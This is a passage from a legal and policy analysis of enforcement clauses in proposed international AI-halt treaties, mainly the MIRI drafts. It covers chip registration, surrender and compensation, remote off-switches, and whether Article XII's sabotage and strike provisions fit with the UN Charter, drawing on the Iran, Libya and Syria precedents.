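The destruction rule is meant to stop a state from claiming to have scrapped chips that it has kept. Broken and surplus chips count as working ones until the technical body has a certificate of their destruction, so 17 broken H100s stored together would still be a covered chip cluster. Owners may not salvage parts without permission. Article V.7 also forbids Parties to destroy chips without oversight and makes no exception for Protective Actions, although Article XII allows military action to destroy AI hardware. If one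 state bombed another's data centre, the state that was bombed would presumably still have to account for every chip there.

### Why concentration makes chips easier to disable

Article V requires each state to gather its larger clusters into declared sites, and the technical body can ask for fewer sites if there are too many to monitor. One reason, according to Scher and colleagues, is to guard against breakout, because officials can watch and disable chips more easily when they are together, and a state that expects to lose its chips has less reason to attempt breakout.

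The world's roughly 15 million H100-equivalents would fill 150 sites if each site held 100,000. If they were split into separate sets of 16, there would be more than 900,000 sets, too many for any government to switch off in a week.

Concentrating chips at declared sites makes them easier to attack, which is a drawback for a state deciding whether to join. The annotations in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* use Iran to illustrate the benefits of concentration. In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to run its enrichment centrifuges only at Natanz and Fordow. Israel and the United States struck both sites in June 2025, and a government could reasonably conclude that declaring a site makes it a target. The November draft omits the example and uses "disable" where the September notes use "destroy" in describing what concentration makes easier.

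Iran also shows the limits of relying on targets being concentrated at known sites. Such sites are easy to hit, but striking them doesn't reach anything a state has already moved elsewhere. After the strikes on Iran, the IAEA could not confirm where the country was keeping roughly 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

Neither draft requires data centres to be away from cities. Many are already near cities, and the drafters expect that officials could shut one down without much harm to people nearby. That is much more plausible for switching off the power than for an air strike.

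### Location checks and off-switches in 2026

By late 2026, companies could check roughly where some AI chips were, but Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, offered no way to switch them off remotely. Its location service dates from December 2025, when Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking & Smuggling* (2025) reported that the service had no "kill switch".

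On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced a wider programme to oversee how customers buy, install and use its technology. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the programme requires cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to run Nvidia's free Fleet Intelligence software. The software covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if each were as powerful as two or three H100s, they would provide less than 2% of the world's AI computing power. A Chinese report, *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (凤凰网, 2026), says that the software is neither a built-in GPS tracker nor a remote shutdown system, and that Nvidia has not made clear whether customers must install it on equipment they already own.

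The software estimates location from data about the servers and from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that responds within one millisecond can be at most 100 kilometres away. A slow response is much weaker evidence of location, because ordinary networks also add delays.

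*NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that such checks can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. A circle with that radius covers about 3,200 square kilometres, twice the area of Greater London. This is accurate enough to show that a chip has not left Malaysia for China, which is what American export controls require. Under a halt treaty, inspectors would also need to know which building the chip is in, so they would still have to count chips on site.

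American law may soon require such checks. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips abroad. The options include inspections, company statements and signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor who discussed the technical details with Nvidia, recalls its staff saying "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia put nothing in writing, but eight months after the association's complaint it decided to demand location checks from its own customers, which makes the industry's doubts look exaggerated.

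*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The mechanism is meant to reveal whether someone has diverted a chip illegally, and an off-switch would go well beyond that. The clause also covers only chips that companies export or transfer abroad, whereas a treaty would have to cover chips inside the United States too. Rehman objects that the bill allows only "periodic" audits, which owners could anticipate. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on December 3 to add the bill to the annual defence bill, but it was not yet law.

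Nvidia, the main supplier, and China, one of the treaty's two intended founders, both resist off-switches. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in this position, but the worry is fair, since a single flaw could expose a whole country's chips to a criminal or an enemy. Chinese officials have warned the company against both tracking features and possible backdoors, according to Vietnam Star, but China would have to accept both under the November draft.

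Scher and colleagues do not count on remote control of chips being ready. They cite estimates that less secure versions might take only months to develop, and that new chips with strong protections might take about four years. They hope that technicians could refit existing chips in one to two years if officials already knew where the chips were. Until then, they expect that either inspectors will have to be on site or the chips will have to stay off. Some data centres could therefore stay powered off under Article VII.3 for years without anyone being accused of a breach.

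### Mutual switches, shared licences and chips held abroad

In the notes to both drafts, MIRI suggests three stronger arrangements to discourage states from leaving the treaty. Each would also work against a state that stayed in and cheated.

The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that would let either permanently shut down the other's chips. Neither would need the other's consent, so a founder could not protect itself with a veto, as it can in the November draft. But a government that planned to break the treaty would have a strong reason to use its switch first, and one that misread an innocent event could not undo the damage. A switch that only paused the chips would be safer but would deter less.

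Alternatively, factories could build a lock into every new AI chip that would stop it from working unless several states kept renewing its licence. As with the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran, the penalty would take effect unless states agreed to prevent it. But any state whose approval was required could stop the chips used by another's hospitals and banks over an unrelated trade dispute. Requiring approval from only three of five states, for example, would reduce this risk.

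The larger the cluster, the shorter its licences would have to be. A monthly licence might be short enough for a cluster of 1,000 H100s, which would need about a month to reach the training ban's threshold. For 100,000 H100s, a licence would have to expire in less than seven hours, so even a short communications failure could halt legitimate work. Older chips without locks would also keep running until they wore out.

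States could instead keep important chips in a third country, which could confiscate or destroy them if their owner left the treaty. This needs no new technology, because the host can cut the power. But the host must be a country that both sides trust and neither can bully. It would also have physical access to machines holding another country's commercial and perhaps military secrets, so large states would probably accept the arrangement only for some of their chips.

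### Owners and compensation

Companies own most large data centres, and the drafts let them keep the buildings and chips, subject to monitoring. Neither draft has a clause on compensation. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Scher and colleagues suggest that the government could use this power to gather chips into declared sites.

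In American courts, an innocent owner would probably have a good claim to compensation for surrendered chips but a weaker one for chips that had to be switched off or destroyed, even if the loss was the same. This inference rests on three Supreme Court rulings about other kinds of property. In 2015 the Court ruled that the government must pay when it physically takes personal property, in that case part of a raisin crop. But it refused compensation in 1958 to the owners of gold mines that the government had ordered closed during the Second World War, and in 1952 to oil companies whose Manila depots the US Army had destroyed to keep them from the Japanese.

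A company that broke the law would have little claim over the loss of its chips. The outcome is less clear for a company that rented its chips to a customer who lied about the work. In 1996 the US Supreme Court held that a state could confiscate a car that a man had used in a crime, even though his wife owned half of it and had not known about the crime. A court might treat the chip owner as harshly, which would at least give cloud companies a reason to check their customers.

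At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, compensating owners would cost about $310 million for 10,000 chips and $3.1 billion for 100,000. Compensation normally follows market value, but a ban on large training runs would itself change the value of large clusters, so a treaty law would need to specify the date at which they are valued.

Foreign ownership complicates such an order. Suppose a Chinese company owned the 10,000 chips in Malaysia. If the council ordered Malaysia to give them up, Malaysia might have to compensate the company, because many investment treaties let foreign companies bring expropriation claims before an international tribunal. A halt treaty could bar such claims, or make whoever ran the forbidden training pay the owner. Neither change would stop China from blocking the order to protect its company, because the November draft gives China a veto.

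### Hospitals and firms that depend on the chips

Under Article XII, states that take Protective Actions must minimise harm to civilians and essential services where practical. The drafts impose no such duty when chips are surrendered, powered off or remotely deactivated, although these measures are more likely to be used. A hospital could lose the AI system it uses to read scans overnight because inspectors could not verify another customer's work in the same building.

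The treaty might make this more common, because owners of smaller clusters may have to move their chips into larger data centres and use them remotely. A university hospital's machines could then end up beside those of a company that cheats. Article V asks states to keep AI chips apart from other computers, which should spare the hospital's patient records and payroll, but the drafters consider that separation optional.

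A treaty could protect such users by requiring each declared site to keep a list of essential services and a second site ready to take them over. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, so the backup could be small. If that fails, officials could restrict the connections between groups of chips before cutting the power. Article VII.4 already allows such restrictions, and the scans could continue under them.

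### Who keeps the chips

Article XI.3(b) doesn't specify who receives surrendered hardware. The council could presumably choose a recipient, but the drafts don't specify whether the recipient may use the chips or who pays to store them. They are a little clearer about a departing state, which must either place its chips under council-approved control or make them permanently unusable.

Delay is also a problem, because a state must give 14 days' notice before it moves AI chips, except in emergencies. That is almost long enough for Malaysia's 10,000 chips to repeat the forbidden training run. A surrender order should therefore require the chips to be switched off immediately, even if they are removed later.

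Libya surrendered its nuclear weapons equipment in a quick and orderly way after renouncing its secret weapons programme in December 2003. In January 2004 an American aircraft carried about 25 tonnes of documents and equipment, including centrifuge parts, to a laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and a ship took away a much larger load in March. The United States and Britain handled the removal, and the IAEA verified it. Russia, which had supplied Libya with highly enriched uranium for a research reactor, took it back in stages. Libya held up the last shipment for about a month in late 2009, complaining that it had not received the rewards it expected.

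Removing Syria's chemical weapons was more complicated. After a sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013 and an American threat to bomb, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Danish and Norwegian ships collected them from the port of Latakia. Albania refused to host the destruction, so an American crew neutralised about 600 tonnes, including the most dangerous chemicals, aboard a ship in the Mediterranean. Plants in several countries destroyed the rest. Despite the civil war, the last declared chemicals left Syria in June 2014, though more than four months late.

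These cases are encouraging about moving surrendered chips, but less so about who holds them afterwards. The United States had no use for Libya's centrifuges, since it already had nuclear weapons, and nobody wanted Syria's chemicals, but almost any government would want 10,000 AI chips. If China or the United States voted to make a smaller state surrender its chips and could then keep them, the vote would look self-interested.

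A safer rule would keep the chips switched off and under seal until the case was over. The method is familiar, since the IAEA already has more than 23,000 seals on nuclear facilities worldwide and over 1,400 surveillance cameras. Chips stay useful for only a few years, however, so they would lose much of their value in a long dispute. The council could then have them destroyed under supervision, or sell them to Parties for monitored use and pay innocent owners from the proceeds. A later section covers the return of chips after a mistaken finding.

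### Replacement from new production

Taking chips achieves little if the state can replace them. Both drafts approve chip sales between Parties by default, so unless the technical body objected, Malaysia could surrender 10,000 chips and order 10,000 new ones the next day. The council could probably prevent this through its power to restrict the AI activities of a state in breach, but a surrender order should include a ban on purchases from the start.

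A state with its own chip factories is harder to deprive of AI chips. If it made 10,000 a month, it could replace 100,000 in ten months. Most countries could not do this, since Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has an emerging supply chain of its own.

The drafts include two ways to limit chip production, but neither is a penalty for a breach. Article VI.2 halts production at any factory where officials cannot track the chips, and Article VI.7 of the November draft lets the council cap yearly production. A properly monitored factory could keep working after its government had broken the treaty. If that government was China's, it could also veto a lower cap.

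### Chips missing from the register

A surrender order can be enforced only against chips that someone knows about. Libya and Syria both handed over the chemical weapons they had declared and kept others hidden. Libya declared its stockpile in 2004, but after Muammar Gaddafi's fall in 2011, the new authorities reported several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard agent that he had not declared.

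Syria concealed much more. From 2014 onwards, OPCW experts found gaps and contradictions in its declaration. In April 2017, nearly three years after the last declared chemicals had left the country, the Syrian air force attacked Khan Shaykhun with sarin, according to UN and OPCW investigators. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 undeclared sites might have been involved in the programme. In both countries, the fullest evidence emerged only after the government that made the declaration had fallen.

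The removals were still worthwhile, because 1,300 tonnes of chemicals can do far more harm than whatever Syria held back. This reasoning is weaker for AI, because if a state gave up 99,000 of 100,000 chips, the remaining 1,000 could still complete a forbidden training run in about a month.

The technical body could compare the chips a state hands over with those manufacturers sold there, which would give officials an advantage over the inspectors in Syria. This is possible because few factories make advanced chips and the treaty's register records serial numbers where they exist. The check would be strong for chips made after the treaty began, but much weaker for chips that smugglers had already moved.

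## Armed force and sabotage against forbidden AI development

Article XII of the MIRI drafts lets any Party sabotage, seize or bomb another country's AI hardware without a finding that the country has breached the treaty. The article is for cases where a government denies having chips or refuses to surrender those on its register. The other five proposals appear to have no similar clause.

### What Article XII allows

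Both drafts set nearly the same conditions for a Protective Action. A Party may take one if there is credible evidence that a state "or other actor" is carrying out activities aimed at developing or deploying ASI, or "imminently intends" to do so. The target may be a Party or a non-Party. The activities must also violate at least one of six articles, which contain the general ban on ASI and the rules on training runs, chip clusters, chip production, chip use and restricted research.

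Article X, on inspections, is not one of the six. A state that refused inspectors would break the treaty, but the refusal alone would not justify an attack. However, an accuser would probably present the refusal as evidence of hidden work.

A Protective Action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. The article gives four examples of permitted means.

| Means | What it might look like | What could survive it |
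|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Malware that quietly corrupts a training run | The chips |
| Interdiction or seizure of chip clusters | A navy stops a ship carrying servers | The chips, in the hands of whoever took them |
| Military action against AI hardware | An air strike on a server hall | Copies of the model stored elsewhere |
| Physical disablement of facilities or assets | Saboteurs cut a data centre's power line | The chips, once the power returns |

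The list is open-ended and the article does not rank the means, so a Party need not try malware before using missiles, although proportionality would usually favor trying malware first.

The duty to minimise harm to civilians applies only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The law of armed conflict is stricter. It forbids any attack expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and a treaty between some states could not relax that rule for civilians of states outside it.

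The article does not mention researchers. Scher and colleagues report a common belief that frontier AI development depends on a group of people probably numbering in the hundreds. A state might therefore conclude that killing them would set a project back further than destroying its chips. Israel killed Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025. Nicholas Tsagourias, a law professor at the University of Sheffield, argued in Articles of War's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* (2025) that such scientists can be lawful targets because they are hard to replace. The same reasoning could extend to AI engineers. MIRI's examples cover only hardware, facilities and assets, which suggests that the drafters did not intend to permit killing researchers, but an explicit ban would be sensible.

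Article XII forbids using a Protective Action as a pretext for taking territory, changing a regime, extracting resources or pursuing broader military aims. It also bans annexation and permanent occupation. Temporary occupation remains possible, for instance to guard a data centre while engineers remove the chips.

The acting state must publish a statement that explains its purpose, identifies its targets and commits it to stop once specified conditions are met. The statement is due when the action begins "or as soon as security permits", so covert sabotage could stay secret for years. MIRI's example of sabotage is Stuxnet, the malware that destroyed many Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010. The United States and Israel reportedly created it, but neither has officially admitted it.

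Parties promise not to treat "measured" Protective Actions as provocative or answer them with reprisals or sanctions. They also agree that an action meeting the article's conditions is neither aggression nor a justification for using force. A bombed state would therefore have given up its right to retaliate only if the attack met those conditions. Because the council reviews the action afterwards, the bombed state would have to judge for itself whether its promise applied in the first hours, when retaliation is most likely.

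### The case for a right to strike

The text of Article XII and its notes contain an argument with four premises:

1. ASI built anywhere would threaten everyone.
2. Waiting could be fatal.
3. The right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter covers this threat.
4. Stating the threat of force openly deters states from breaking the treaty.

Someone could accept that ASI is dangerous and still object to how the drafters use the first premise, because the danger of ASI in general differs from the danger of one particular data centre. Even if ASI had a 10% chance of killing everyone, a single oversized training run might have only a tiny chance of producing it. Scher and colleagues reply that no one can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous, so the limits must be conservative. That is a good argument for low limits and frequent inspections, but a weaker one for an air strike,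 which does certain harm to prevent a harm that may be very unlikely.

The second premise depends on how quickly ASI could follow a breach. Scher and colleagues write that AI systems doing AI research might produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years, which could leave time for inspections and sanctions. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) reports that David Abecassis, a co-author of Scher's, has suggested elsewhere that this stage could take only days to weeks. The MIRI team has another reason not to wait, which is that the owner of a dangerous model can run it without any further training. The useful deadline is therefore the end of the training run rather than the arrival of ASI. This justifies stopping the run early, but cutting the power might be as effective as bombing.

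A critic of the third premise can point out that Article 51 allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. Article XII says the scale and speed of the threat may still require pre-emptive action. The notes add that states protecting their own security is "a reality regardless of precedent". States do behave this way, but that does not make their behaviour lawful.

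The fourth premise has an incentive problem. A government that cheats and is bombed loses the same ASI project it would have given up by obeying the treaty, so it may think cheating is worth a try. Hendrycks and Khoja attribute this objection to Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, and colleagues, who were discussing sabotage outside a treaty. They report that Abecassis also doubts that such attacks would hurt a determined rival enough to deter it. MIRI answers that clear consequences strengthen deterrence, and that force must be available against governments that wrongly expect to benefit from ASI. A treaty adds to the penalties for cheating, because the cheat could also lose its supply of chips and face sanctions, but those penalties do not depend on Article XII.

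### Self-defence before an attack

The UN Charter bans states from threatening or using force against each other, with two exceptions. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) lists these as Security Council authorisation and self-defence against an actual armed attack. Many lawyers think self-defence also covers attacks that have not yet begun, but they disagree about how far it extends. The table applies four readings to the case of a state that is secretly training a system it hopes will become ASI.

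| Reading of self-defence | When a state may strike | Would it cover the secret project? |
|---|---|---|
| After an attack | An armed attack has begun | No |
| Imminent attack | An attack is about to happen | No, unless the state is about to attack |
| Last window | An enemy is committed to attacking, and this is the last chance to stop it | Only with evidence that the state plans to attack using ASI |
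| Prevention | A grave threat may arise later | Yes |

The classic test for an imminent attack comes from a British raid on an American steamboat, the *Caroline*, in 1837. It requires a need for self-defence that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment of deliberation". The prevention reading would suit MIRI best, but the legal scholar Marko Milanovic, quoted in Middle East Eye, says most international lawyers consider it "legally untenable".

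Tsagourias defends a broad version of the last-window reading, based on how grave and how likely the threatened attack is, what the enemy can do, and whether there will be another chance to stop it. Britain, Australia and the United States have adopted a similar approach. The gravity of extinction would favour MIRI, but the other factors would be much harder to show. A post on Völkerrechtsblog argues that even this reading requires the enemy's leaders to have irrevocably committed themselves to an attack.

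A laboratory that hopes its ASI will cure cancer has made no such commitment. If the system escaped and killed everyone, that would be an accident, and MIRI worries mainly about accidents. Self-defence is a stronger justification if a government wants ASI in order to dominate its rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that other states could regard such a project as an act of war, and expect international norms to shift as governments grasp the danger. Norms may shift in this way, but the change would not cover a government that was merely reckless.

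International law has a separate plea of necessity for some dangers that are not attacks. In 1967 Britain bombed the wreck of the oil tanker *Torrey Canyon*, outside its territorial waters, to limit an oil spill. But under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, necessity cannot excuse breaching a rule so basic that states may not set it aside, such as the ban on aggression. The plea would therefore probably not cover an air strike on a data centre, though it might cover milder sabotage. Malware that corrupts files without causing physical damage may not count as force, but it would probably still violate the other state's sovereignty.

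Lawyers applying the Charter ask whether an attack is imminent, but under Article XII it is enough that the forbidden work is imminent. A Party could therefore destroy a server hall before training had begun, when ASI might be years away.

### Whether a treaty can override the Charter

Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a member's Charter obligations prevail over those under any other treaty, so Article XII could not release the United States or China from the Charter's ban on force. The Charter would also override the promise not to impose sanctions if the Security Council ordered sanctions against the attacker, although either country could veto such an order.

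More seriously, the ban on force is widely considered a peremptory norm, a rule that no treaty can set aside, though some lawyers give this status only to the ban on aggression. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if it conflicts with such a norm when states conclude it, and judges may not save it by removing the offending clause. In the worst case, Article XII would therefore invalidate the training limits, the chip register and the inspections too.

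A court would probably avoid that result by reading Article XII as permitting only the force that the Charter already permits. The article would then add very little to a state's existing rights. The drafters could remove the risk by requiring Protective Actions to comply with the Charter, or by moving the article into a separate agreement. They already included a similar requirement in Article X, which says intelligence gathering must follow "generally recognized principles of international law".

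States could in theory create a new exception to the ban on the use of force. Terry Gill, an emeritus professor of military law at the University of Amsterdam, writes in Articles of War's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) that a right to use force against the spread of weapons of mass destruction would need the acceptance of at least the overwhelming majority of states, which he thinks very unlikely. A halt treaty with nearly universal membership might come close to that level of acceptance for AI, but MIRI's would start with far fewer members.

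The UN Charter's ban on threats is a problem for the fourth premise. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that threatening force is illegal if using it would be. If Article XII allows illegal strikes, a state may break the law just by invoking the article to deter a rival.

### Consent in advance

A state can lawfully invite foreign troops onto its territory, as Mali invited France in 2013. Supporters of Article XII could argue that every Party gave a similar invitation by joining the treaty. Such consent might make strikes on Parties lawful, but it would not cover strikes on non-Parties.

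The closest equivalent is Article 4(h) of the African Union's founding treaty, which lets the Union intervene in a member state in response to war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity. *The end of humanitarian intervention* calls these powers unprecedented. Opinio Juris' *Why Art. 4(h) of the AU’s Constitutive Act Does Not Support UHI* (2018) argues that such an intervention would rest on consent, because members gave the Union's Assembly this power when they ratified the treaty. Lawyers still disagree about whether the Union would also need permission from the UN Security Council. Afronomicslaw's *Intervention in Response to Atrocities* takes the wording of the UN Charter to imply that it would.

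Even if Article 4(h) is valid, it requires a decision by the Union's heads of state, whereas Article XII lets a single Party decide. A state can also withdraw its consent once intervention is proposed. In December 2015 the Union's security council approved a force of 5,000 for Burundi and threatened to use Article 4(h) if the government refused the force. Burundi refused, and the next month the heads of state declined to send it.

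The 1960 Treaty of Guarantee for Cyprus is closer to Article XII because it let individual states act. If Britain, Greece and Turkey could not agree on a joint response to a breach, each reserved "the right to take action with the sole aim of re-establishing" the settlement the treaty created. Turkey relied on this clause when it invaded in July 1974, five days after a coup backed by the Greek junta. Kareklas, in *International Law on the Turkish Military Intervention of Cyprus*, considers the clause Turkey's strongest legal argument. It does not mention armed force, and lawyers still dispute whether "action" included it. A legal opinion on the Turkish Foreign Ministry's website discusses the claim that the treaty is void because it conflicts with a peremptory norm.

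What happened in Cyprus suggests that the limits in Article XII may not work. The coup government fell within days, but Turkish forces advanced again in August and have controlled more than a third of the island since. The words "sole aim" did not prevent this, and a ban on permanent occupation might not either, because an occupier can always call its presence temporary.

Consent to narrower actions has a better record. Under a 2004 agreement, American officers may board a Liberian ship on the high seas if they suspect it of carrying material for weapons of mass destruction and Liberia has not answered a request to board within two hours. A halt treaty could use the same method for chip shipments. It could also let inspectors cut the power at a declared site after a fixed warning period. Governments would be more likely to honour permission for a specific act than general permission to bomb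 them.

### Iran, June 2025

MIRI's notes cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent for Protective Actions. The day before Israel began bombing, the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with nuclear safeguards, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, according to UN Geneva's *Atomic watchdog says Iran not complying with nuclear safeguards* (2025).

The IAEA board's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) found that Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities, but did not declare that Iran was building a bomb. The agency linked the sites involved to an organised secret programme that had lasted until the early 2000s, and could not rule out that Iran had diverted material to weapons. The board supported talks between Washington and Tehran, and did not report Iran to the Security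 Council until September 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*.

The United States joined in on June 22, when its bombers hit the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and missiles from submarines hit Isfahan. MIRI cites both countries' strikes in support of a treaty article whose conditions they would probably not have met.

| Condition in Article XII | What happened |
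|---|---|
| Credible evidence of a forbidden aim | Israel cited secret intelligence, but American agencies had concluded that Iran had not decided to build a bomb |
| Milder measures first | Sanctions had lasted for years, but new talks were due that weekend |
| Limited targets | Israel attacked nuclear sites, but also military leaders and a prison |
| No regime change | Gill describes implicit threats of regime change |
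| Public statement | Both states explained themselves to the Security Council |
| No retaliation | Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar |

Legal opinion was mostly against the strikes. Gill concluded that they looked more like preventive war than self-defence, partly because negotiations were still under way. Milanovic called the Israeli attack "almost certainly illegal", and a group of international lawyers published a petition on Völkerrechtsblog against both countries' strikes. Tsagourias took the opposite view, arguing that Israel could not safely wait for a nuclear attack. The United States claimed to be defending Israel, so its legal case depended heavily on Israel's. Several Western governments reaffirmed Israel's right to self-defence, according to Just Security, but when the Security Council met on June 22, only Israel clearly supported the American strikes.

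Even Gill allows that states sometimes tolerate force that has no clear legal basis. Possible examples are the American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962 and Israel's attack on a Syrian reactor in 2007. Gill argues that in both cases a negotiated settlement was almost impossible and the state used no more force than it needed. These are close to the conditions in Article XII, so a strike that met them might escape condemnation even if it was illegal.

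The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. But a year and a half later, inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites and Iran had not accounted for its highly enriched uranium, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). In November 2025 the IAEA's board urged Iran to comply fully, and Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on resuming inspections, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that the war that began on February 28, 2026, brought new attacks on nuclear facilities.

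The bombing also prevented an inspection of another enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran had declared on June 12 and inspectors had planned to visit the next day. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

After a strike on a data centre, a state would have little reason to let inspectors look for surviving copies of the model. Force therefore seems most useful before a dangerous model exists, which is also when the evidence of danger is weakest.

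### A strike between nuclear powers

All the precedents in MIRI's notes involve attacks on countries without nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964, before its first test, and decided against it. Soviet officials raised the idea in 1969, when China already had the bomb, but did not attack either. An American strike on a Chinese data centre, or a Chinese strike on one in Texas, would be far more dangerous than the attacks on Iran.

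Suppose American analysts find what they believe is a forbidden training run in western China. Under the November draft, China can veto both an inspection and a breach finding, so the United States turns to Article XII. China might not notice a malware attack for weeks, and could treat the damage as a technical fault. If the United States launched cruise missiles instead, Chinese commanders would have minutes to decide whether they carried nuclear warheads and whether more were coming, perhaps before the United States had made its public statement.

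China would have promised not to retaliate, but it could argue that the evidence was not credible or that the strike was disproportionate. It would also face pressure at home to respond. The promise would be most useful to a government that already wanted to avoid war, which could present its restraint as respect for the treaty. Iran showed such restraint without a treaty when it warned Qatar before its missile attack on the American base there. President Trump then chose not to respond.

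The treaty's test of proportionality is also hard to apply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strike halves the danger from a training run but has a 2% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills 2 billion people. That risk of war amounts to 40 million expected deaths (0.02 × 2 billion). The table shows the expected benefit for a world population of 8 billion.

| Chance that the run leads to ASI | Chance that ASI kills everyone | Expected lives saved by the strike |
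|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 4 million |
| 10% | 10% | 40 million |
| 10% | 95% | 380 million |

On these assumptions, the strike causes ten times as many deaths as it prevents in the first case, an equal number in the second, and prevents almost ten times as many as it causes in the third. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for striking, because extinction would prevent them all. Two governments with the same satellite images could therefore reach opposite conclusions in good faith, only because they disagree about ASI. The article does not specify whose estimate counts.

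A sensible version of Article XII would permit cyber operations and other reversible sabotage between nuclear powers, but not air strikes. It would deter less, but a threat to bomb a nuclear power is hard to believe anyway.

### Sabotage without a treaty

Some writers expect states to sabotage each other's AI projects whether or not they have a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state that builds superintelligence will either control it, and could then undermine its rivals' security, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Both outcomes are bad for rivals, so they would probably threaten sabotage to keep the state from building it.

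| | Article XII | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | A treaty clause that cites self-defence | Each state's interest in its own survival |
| Trigger | Credible evidence of forbidden work aimed at ASI | A project that looks like an imminent threat, especially one in which AI systems carry out AI research by themselves |
| Means | From malware to air strikes, in no set order | Escalating steps of sabotage |
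| Promise not to retaliate | Yes | No |
| Limits on the saboteur's own AI work | The same as everyone else's | None, though rivals can sabotage it too |

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one state could gain a decisive lead, because American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country whose AI systems fully automated AI research could suddenly pull far ahead. They also expect most such projects to need months or years to reach superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. Both claims can be true, but rivals would have that time only if their intelligence services recognised automated research soon after it began.

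Rehman and colleagues worry that states would attack too early because of poor intelligence. Jason Ross Arnold makes the related point that rival projects are hard to observe and their abilities could jump suddenly. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that these dangers are real, but attribute them to the race for ASI, not to MAIM. They suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their models. Their point is fair, but it shows only that MAIM may be better than an uncontrolled race, and a treaty might be better than both.

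Critics also complain that MAIM has no clear red line. Hendrycks and Khoja name fully automated AI research as one, and argue that some ambiguity can help. The United States has not specified exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid with a cyberattack. A halt treaty has a clearer line, because inspectors can measure whether a run exceeded 10^24 FLOP. But a state that attacked every run above that threshold would mostly be attacking ordinary projects.

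MIRI could usefully borrow MAIM's escalation ladder. A state might have to try disrupting a training run first, then disabling the equipment that supplies it, before considering destroying the chips. Each step would give the other side a chance to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that more stable forms of MAIM would include verification and enforcement, and see the threat of sabotage as a way to bring reluctant states to an agreement. They compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Since they wrote in September 2025, Iran has kept inspectors out of its bombed sites, which suggests that sabotage can also make verification harder.

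### Treaties that leave force out

Among the other proposals, the compute-cap draft comes closest to providing for armed force, through its reports to the Security Council, which can authorize force. TAISC, PauseAI's list, the conditional treaty and *A Narrow Path* have no known provision for force between states. No stated reason for leaving it out is known.

The omission would spare parties from accepting a clause that might be void, and a government could join without telling its voters that it had agreed to let foreign countries bomb its data centres. But leaving the clause out would not protect anyone from attack. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no clause like Article XII, and Israel and the United States still bombed Iran while it was a member.

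## States that never join or that leave

Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no duties or rights for an outside state without its consent. If Brazil never joined a halt treaty and trained a model with 10^26 FLOP, the Executive Council could not find it in breach. Brazil could still face sabotage or air strikes under the MIRI drafts.

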